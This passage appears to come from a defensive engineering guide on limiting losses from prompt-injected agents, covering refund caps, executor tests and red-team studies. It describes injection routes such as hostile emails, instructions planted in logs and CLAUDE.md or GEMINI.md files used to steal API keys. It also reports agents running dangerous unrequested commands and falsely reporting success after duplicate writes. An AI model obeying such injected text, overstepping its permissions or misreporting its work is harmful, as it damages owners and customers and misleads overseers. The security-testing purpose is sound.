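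Maintainers can raise an item to "approved" with a label or, if the developer allows it, an emoji reaction. If one maintainer endorses an item and another disapproves of it, the disapproval takes precedence, and nothing overrides a block. A maintainer might endorse an issue without noticing text hidden in it. The developer should keep approval labels off the list of labels the agent may add, in case an injection can make the agent approve the item that contains it.

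The filter assigns trust by account, so an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account gets the maintainer's trust level. Similarly, if an employee pastes a customer's email into an issue in a private repository, the filter treats the email as approved.

The support desk cannot filter out customers, but it can use a similar ranking to decide which tools a run receives. A ticket from a logged-in customer could start a run with the refund tool, while an email from an unknown sender could start one that can only tag and draft. The shop would lose little, because the refund tool already needs an order that a logged-in customer or an employee has linked to the ticket. The restriction would also stop an anonymous email from using up the refund cap. It would not help if an honest customer logged in and forwarded a hostile message.

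### Whether caps breed false confidence

Caps can make a company less careful. A manager who hears that refunds can cost at most $1,000 a day may stop reading the refund reports, or connect the agent to more customer records because it seems safe. But the cap covers only refunds, and access to more records increases a different risk that has no figure attached. In the GitLost workflow, for example, a reviewer who saw the read-only permissions and the single type of write would have had little reason to check the token's scope.

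Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data*, similarly argues that private repositories protected code only while every reader was a human employee. Once an agent can read these repositories, he argues, companies should assume that one well-crafted GitHub issue could make the contents public.

A capped loss is easier to insure, detect and repair than an open-ended one. The shop can set aside $2,500 for its worst weekend, and an insurer can more easily price a loss with a fixed maximum. Reaching the cap also alerts staff to a fast attack. Afterwards they have at most 75 refunds to investigate for each day of the attack, whereas an overnight attack without the cap could leave them with 2,000.

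This reply is convincing for small refunds. Removing the cap would not make the manager read the reports, and it would make a mistake far more expensive. The shop can reduce the false confidence by recording what each cap does not cover. Its risk register could list "Disclosure of customer data: no maximum" next to "Refunds: $1,000 a day".

The reply fails for disclosure because the loss has no fixed maximum and nobody can make published data private again. Insurance might pay for lawyers and for notifying customers, but it would not help a person whose address had reached a violent former partner. An agent with access to such data needs limits on what it can read and where it can send data, whatever its cap.

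A daily cap also fails for safety-critical changes. If a hospital let an agent edit medication doses, a cap of one change a day would still allow one fatal dose, and the patient might receive it before anyone reviewed the day's log. A pharmacist or doctor has to check each change before it takes effect. Software can enforce a fixed safe range for each drug, but a dose within that range may still be wrong for a particular patient.

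A daily cap on irreversible payments sets a maximum loss, but staff cannot recover the money. If a small company let an agent make ten supplier payments a day of up to $5,000 each, it could lose $50,000 a day, which might be enough to bankrupt it. A cap on irreversible payments is useful only if the company can afford to lose the full amount, as the shop can with its refunds. For anything larger, an employee should confirm the recipient and the amount through a channel the agent cannot write to.

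## Testing whether the limits hold

A limit can look correct in the executor's settings and still fail when two requests arrive together or a server restarts. The shop should therefore test the executor by itself before letting the agent handle real money, and then test the whole agent.

### Replacing the model with a script

If testers send hostile emails to the whole agent and nothing bad happens, they can't tell whether the executor blocked the attack or the model ignored it. *Parallax* (2026) avoids this with "Assume-Compromise Evaluation", in which a test program bypasses the model and sends harmful tool calls straight to the checks that guard the tools. If the model were included, its safety training would determine most of the results, and a badly configured check could look as good as a strict one.

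To test the limits on the support desk, testers replace the agent with a script that has the same credentials and network access. The script is programmed with every limit and always requests the most harmful write the rules permit. It runs against a copy of the shop's systems, with a stand-in for the payment provider. Testers should count refunds in the stand-in's records, because an executor with a bug may also report the wrong total.

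### Tests for the executor

The tests below assume a temporary cap of 10 refunds in a sliding 24-hour window. The testers turn off the automatic suspension that triggers at the tenth refund in an hour, because it would hide a fault in the cap. They reset the records between tests, and each refund is for a different paid order unless the test repeats one.

| Test | What the script does | Expected result |
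|---|---|---|
| Unlisted write | Requests a ticket deletion and a bank payment | The executor refuses both |
| Bad arguments | Requests refunds of $25.01, $0 and −$5, and one with an added order number | The executor refuses all four |
| Simultaneous requests | Sends 100 refund requests at once through two copies of the executor | Exactly 10 refunds |
| Repeated key | Requests the same refund 50 times, with different reasons | One refund |
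| Changed request, old key | Sends the provider a $12 refund, then a $20 refund with the same key | The provider refuses the second |
| Restart | Makes 6 refunds, kills and restarts the executor, then requests 10 more | 4 more refunds |
| Change of day | Makes 10 refunds just before midnight and requests 10 more just after | No more refunds |
| Several sessions | Opens 20 sessions and requests a refund in each | 10 refunds in total |
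| Lost counter store | Shuts down the refund database, then requests a refund | No refund |
| Ordinary work | Makes one permitted write of each type | All succeed |

The last test is there because an executor that refused everything would pass most of the others.

Testers should run the test with simultaneous requests many times, since two requests may collide only occasionally. If the cap is ten, eleven refunds would mean that two copies of the executor had read the same count. Nine would mean that the executor had reserved room for a refund it never made, which would deny a customer a refund on a busy day.

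The script has to send the changed request directly to the provider's test environment because the executor never lets the agent choose a key. A second test requests a $12 refund through the executor, then a $20 refund on the same order. For the second request, the executor should report the earlier refund and send nothing.

The stand-in should also fail in realistic ways. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on simulated services that lost replies, delivered requests twice, or completed a write 90 seconds after the agent sent it, when the request had timed out. Six leading models duplicated a write in 0.5% of runs when the service had acted but its reply was lost, because they looked for the write before trying again. When the write was late, they found nothing, tried again and duplicated it in 56% of runs. Testing an executor only with lost replies could miss the same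 weakness.

Late writes matter most for destinations that don't accept idempotency keys, such as the shop's help desk. Li also had the software wait before checking whether a write had happened. When writes were delayed by 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs. If the help desk can be that slow, the executor should pass uncertain writes to staff.

The test of the counter store needs a second version, in which the database is running but empty. Some programs create a missing table when they start, so the executor could begin counting from zero and lose its record of which orders it had already refunded. Restoring an old backup has the same effect on recent refunds. The executor should refuse writes until staff have compared its records with the provider's.

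### Comparing the measured loss with the calculated one

The testers then restore the real limits and run the script for 48 hours of simulated time. The total should stay within the $2,500 the shop calculated for a two-day attack, of which $2,000 is refunds.

A script that requests refunds as fast as possible should trigger the automatic suspension after ten refunds, for a loss of $250. A more careful script makes nine refunds an hour, stops at $1,000, and resumes when the earliest refunds leave the 24-hour window. If nobody responds to the warnings, this script should take $2,000 in refunds over two days.

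If the measured loss is higher than the calculated loss, some write is getting past a limit. A much lower loss also needs an explanation. For example, with only 60 test orders, the script could take no more than $1,500, and the test wouldn't show whether the cap works. The script needs more than 80 orders to try to exceed the cap on both days.

The testers should also compare every record in the test systems before and after the attack, and check that each change matches a permitted write in the executor's log. This can reveal losses that a count of refunds would miss, such as a tag that causes another program to issue store credit. The script should also try to contact the payment provider directly and search the agent's files for a key.

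### Testing the whole agent

Once the executor passes, the shop puts the model back and sends the agent a mixture of ordinary and hostile emails. It needs two measurements:

```text
attack success rate  = attacked runs in which the attacker's goal happened
                       / all attacked runs

task completion rate = ordinary tasks the agent completed correctly
                       / all ordinary tasks it attempted
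```

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) uses similar definitions but calls the second measure "utility". The shop should also record how often the agent finishes the customer's real request during an attack.

A low attack success rate means little if the agent can no longer complete its tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues had bypassed, with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10% to zero, but it also reduced the agent's task completion rate from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated for the test still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

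The number of runs matters too. If an attack fails five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 43% at 95% confidence. After 300 failures in 300 independent runs, the upper bound is about 1%, though only for attacks like those tested.

Hu and colleagues' results show how much chance can affect whether an attack succeeds. Their defence uses one agent to read untrusted text and another to act, and limits the messages between them to 100 or 200 characters. On software repair tasks, fixed attacks never succeeded, but an attack designed around the defence succeeded in 11 of 232 tasks (4.7%). When the researchers ran those 11 tasks five more times each, the attack failed every time.

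### LogJack and the limits of a prompt

Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted instructions in cloud logs, error reports and similar records for debugging agents to read. Attackers can often do this without special access, because applications tend to log the input that caused an error. Shah tested eight models on 32 attacks and 10 harmless records, with five runs of each. The test software recorded the agents' commands without executing them.

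The shop should count every harmful write in its tests, because counting only exact matches to the attacker's command would miss some of them. When the prompt said the agent could investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the attacker's exact command in 86.2% of attacked runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but it issued a different dangerous command in 19.4% of attacked runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised an attack and removed the suspicious web address, but still ran the rest of the command, which changed a production setting.

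The test should also run the agent on harmless emails for comparison. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of the runs whose logs contained no attack.

Shah tested only one write restriction, a sentence in the prompt that told the agent not to execute any fixes. Llama still obeyed the attacker in 30.0% of runs, while the other seven models did so in less than 2%. Shah recommends narrower tools, human approval for changes and a program that checks commands, but did not test whether enforcing these limits would stop the attacks.

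### Progent and the AgentDojo benchmark

Progent's rules on tool names and arguments are much closer to the executor's checks. Many results for such defences, including Progent's, come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases in four simulated settings: banking, travel, Slack and general office work. In the original tests, GPT-4o completed 69.0% of tasks without an attack, and attackers achieved their goal in 47.7% of attacked cases. Attacks on Command-R+ succeeded in only 0.95% of cases, but it completed 25.4% of tasks without an attack, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the attacks.

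Besides AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues tested Progent on Agent Security Bench, which has ten agent scenarios. With policies written by a language model, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Policies written by people reduced the rate to zero.

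Two other teams have run Progent on AgentDojo. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), Progent with hand-written policies stopped every attack, and the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks while under attack. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of Progent, against which 24 of 629 attacks (3.8%) succeeded. The agent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.0% reported by Shi and colleagues, who left out two attacks that mislead the agent into choosing a different legitimate hotel. They did so because Progent is not designed to stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs. An attack that makes a support agent issue fraudulent $25 refunds also stays within the permissions its task needs. Progent's results therefore support the narrow list of writes, but they are not evidence about caps.

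AgentDojo's scoring can also be wrong for a defence that blocks calls. In one Slack attack, the benchmark counts the attack as successful if the harmful call appears in the agent's record, even if Progent blocked it. Shi and colleagues corrected those results by hand. *Bounded Agents* describes the opposite case, in which a harmful call goes through but the benchmark counts the attack as failed because it needed data the agent had not yet read. The shop can avoid both errors by checking its own records for refunds and other changes.

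AgentDojo's original attacks are a fixed list, which is why defences that did well against them later failed against attackers who adapted. Its tools are also simulated, so it can miss an attack that depends on how a real system stores passwords.

### GitInject's tests on live workflows

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on real GitHub workflows. For each run, its software creates a temporary repository, submits the attack, checks what happened through GitHub's interface and deletes the repository. The paper tried 11 attacks on five workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, with five runs per attack. At least one serious attack succeeded against every provider's agent.

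The most damaging attacks added a file such as CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md to a proposed code change. The agent's software loaded the file as instructions from the repository's owner, even though a stranger had just submitted it. Isbarov and colleagues put a request to steal Google's API key in the change's description, and it failed in all five runs with each of three Gemini models. The same request succeeded all five times when they put it in GEMINI.md.

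The researchers also rebuilt some of these attacks in AgentDojo to see whether a simulation would have found them. Of the 14 combinations of attack, task and model that worked on GitHub, AgentDojo predicted that 10 would fail. It also predicted that 8 of the 55 that failed on GitHub would succeed. AgentDojo's designers did not build it for this setting, but a developer who relied on it would have missed most of the attacks that worked.

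Isbarov and colleagues then tested several restrictions against nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks:

| Restriction | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Do not save GitHub's access token in the agent's working folder | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools, including its shell | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
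| All three of these | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge code | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Accept changes only from trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Only the tool restriction and the block on merges directly limit what the agent can do. The tool restriction stopped the attacks that used shell commands to steal credentials. It could not stop four attacks that misled the agent into overlooking a security flaw, because the agent can post a misleading review using only permitted writes. The trusted-author rule stopped every attack, but only because it kept the agent from reviewing strangers' code. A support desk with the same rule would have to turn away customers.

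None of these restrictions capped the number of runs or writes. A cap on runs might have limited one of the attacks that still worked, in which a very long description makes the agent use up the owner's budget for model calls. Isbarov and colleagues estimate that this costs up to $1.11 per submission.

### Why a low success rate is not a loss limit

Preventing merges left the attack success rate at nine out of nine, but it stopped a hijacked agent from merging code by itself. Similarly, if every hostile email to the support desk gets a $25 refund, the attack success rate is 100%, but the desk's limits keep the daily loss to $1,000 at most.

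An attack success rate is estimated from a sample of attacks on a particular model and prompt, so one successful injection changes it only slightly. New wording can make the estimate obsolete. A loss limit follows from the executor's rules and holds whatever the model requests, provided that the code is correct and no other program can make the same writes. A single unexplained refund above the cap is enough to disprove the limit.

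In simple cases, researchers can prove the limit. Dongol has a machine-checked proof that an agent with a budget of one message sends at most one. If the agent sends its intended message before it reads any untrusted text, the budget also blocks every injected message. In that example, the agent could still leak a secret through requests to its inbox, because the budget does not count those requests. The support agent has to read the customer's email before it can decide on a refund, so it cannot protect its budget this way.

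The shop needs both measurements because they go out of date for different reasons. It should repeat the injection tests when it changes the model or the prompt, and the executor tests when it changes the code, a key or a permitted write. For harm that has no maximum, such as a leaked address, the executor tests can show only whether the limits on what the agent can read and where it can send data work. The shop must then also rely partly on a low attack success rate.

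### What nobody seems to have measured

No published study appears to isolate the effect of idempotency keys or daily write caps on prompt-injected agents, though several come close.

The best evidence on idempotency keys is Li's experiment, which covered nine models and 25,930 runs. When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it tried again, for example by adding "-retry1". This is good evidence that the executor should choose the key. But Li's agents were trying to avoid duplicates, and an injected agent might try to create them. Li also found that agents reported success in 90% of the runs with a duplicate write, so the shop cannot rely on the agent to notice duplicates.

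*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) capped agents at three, five or seven turns. Under each cap, 12 or 13 injections succeeded, so a tighter cap made almost no difference. An agent that meets an injection early can obey it well within three turns. This result provides little evidence about daily caps, which are meant to limit the total damage after an injection has worked.

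Zhang and colleagues describe limits of 10, 15 or 30 tool calls, and limits on tokens and spending, but they aimed to control the cost of model calls. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests budgets against oversized inputs and artificial timeout errors that keep an agent working. It turns on the budgets and three other protections together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the budgets contribute.

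The shop can fill part of this gap with its own script. Suppose the script asks for ten $25 refunds on each of 20 orders worth $100, and then repeats the test with 60 orders. The executor never refunds more than the order's value. With the automatic suspension and the cap on the number of refunds turned off, the losses in one day should be:

| Controls switched on | 20 orders | 60 orders |
|---|---|---|
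| Neither | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| One refund per order | $500 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 daily cap | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both | $500 | $1,000 |

The one-refund rule limits the loss when the attacker has few orders, and the cap limits it when there are many. These losses are calculated for a script that always requests the maximum. Repeating the test with a real model and hostile emails would show how close an injected agent comes to them.

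### Acceptance checklist

A reviewer should see a record of each result before approving the agent:

- The list of writes covers everything the credentials allow, and someone has made a decision about each one.
- The agent's program cannot read a write key or contact the payment provider.
- The executor refused every unlisted write and bad argument, and completed every ordinary write.
- With a cap of 10, the provider recorded exactly 10 refunds from 100 simultaneous requests.
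- Repeated and reworded requests produced one refund, even when the provider's reply was late or missing.
- The caps held after a restart, past midnight and across sessions, and writes stopped when the counter store was missing or empty.
- The measured loss did not exceed the calculated one, and the script had enough orders to reach the cap.
- The attack success and task completion rates come with the model version, the number of runs and a description of the attacks, some of which adapted to the defences.
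- Staff have practised suspending the agent, and the loss calculation uses a realistic time for them to do it.
- The risk register names every harm that has no maximum, and the limits on reading and destinations that apply to it.
- A named person is responsible for repeating the tests after each change.
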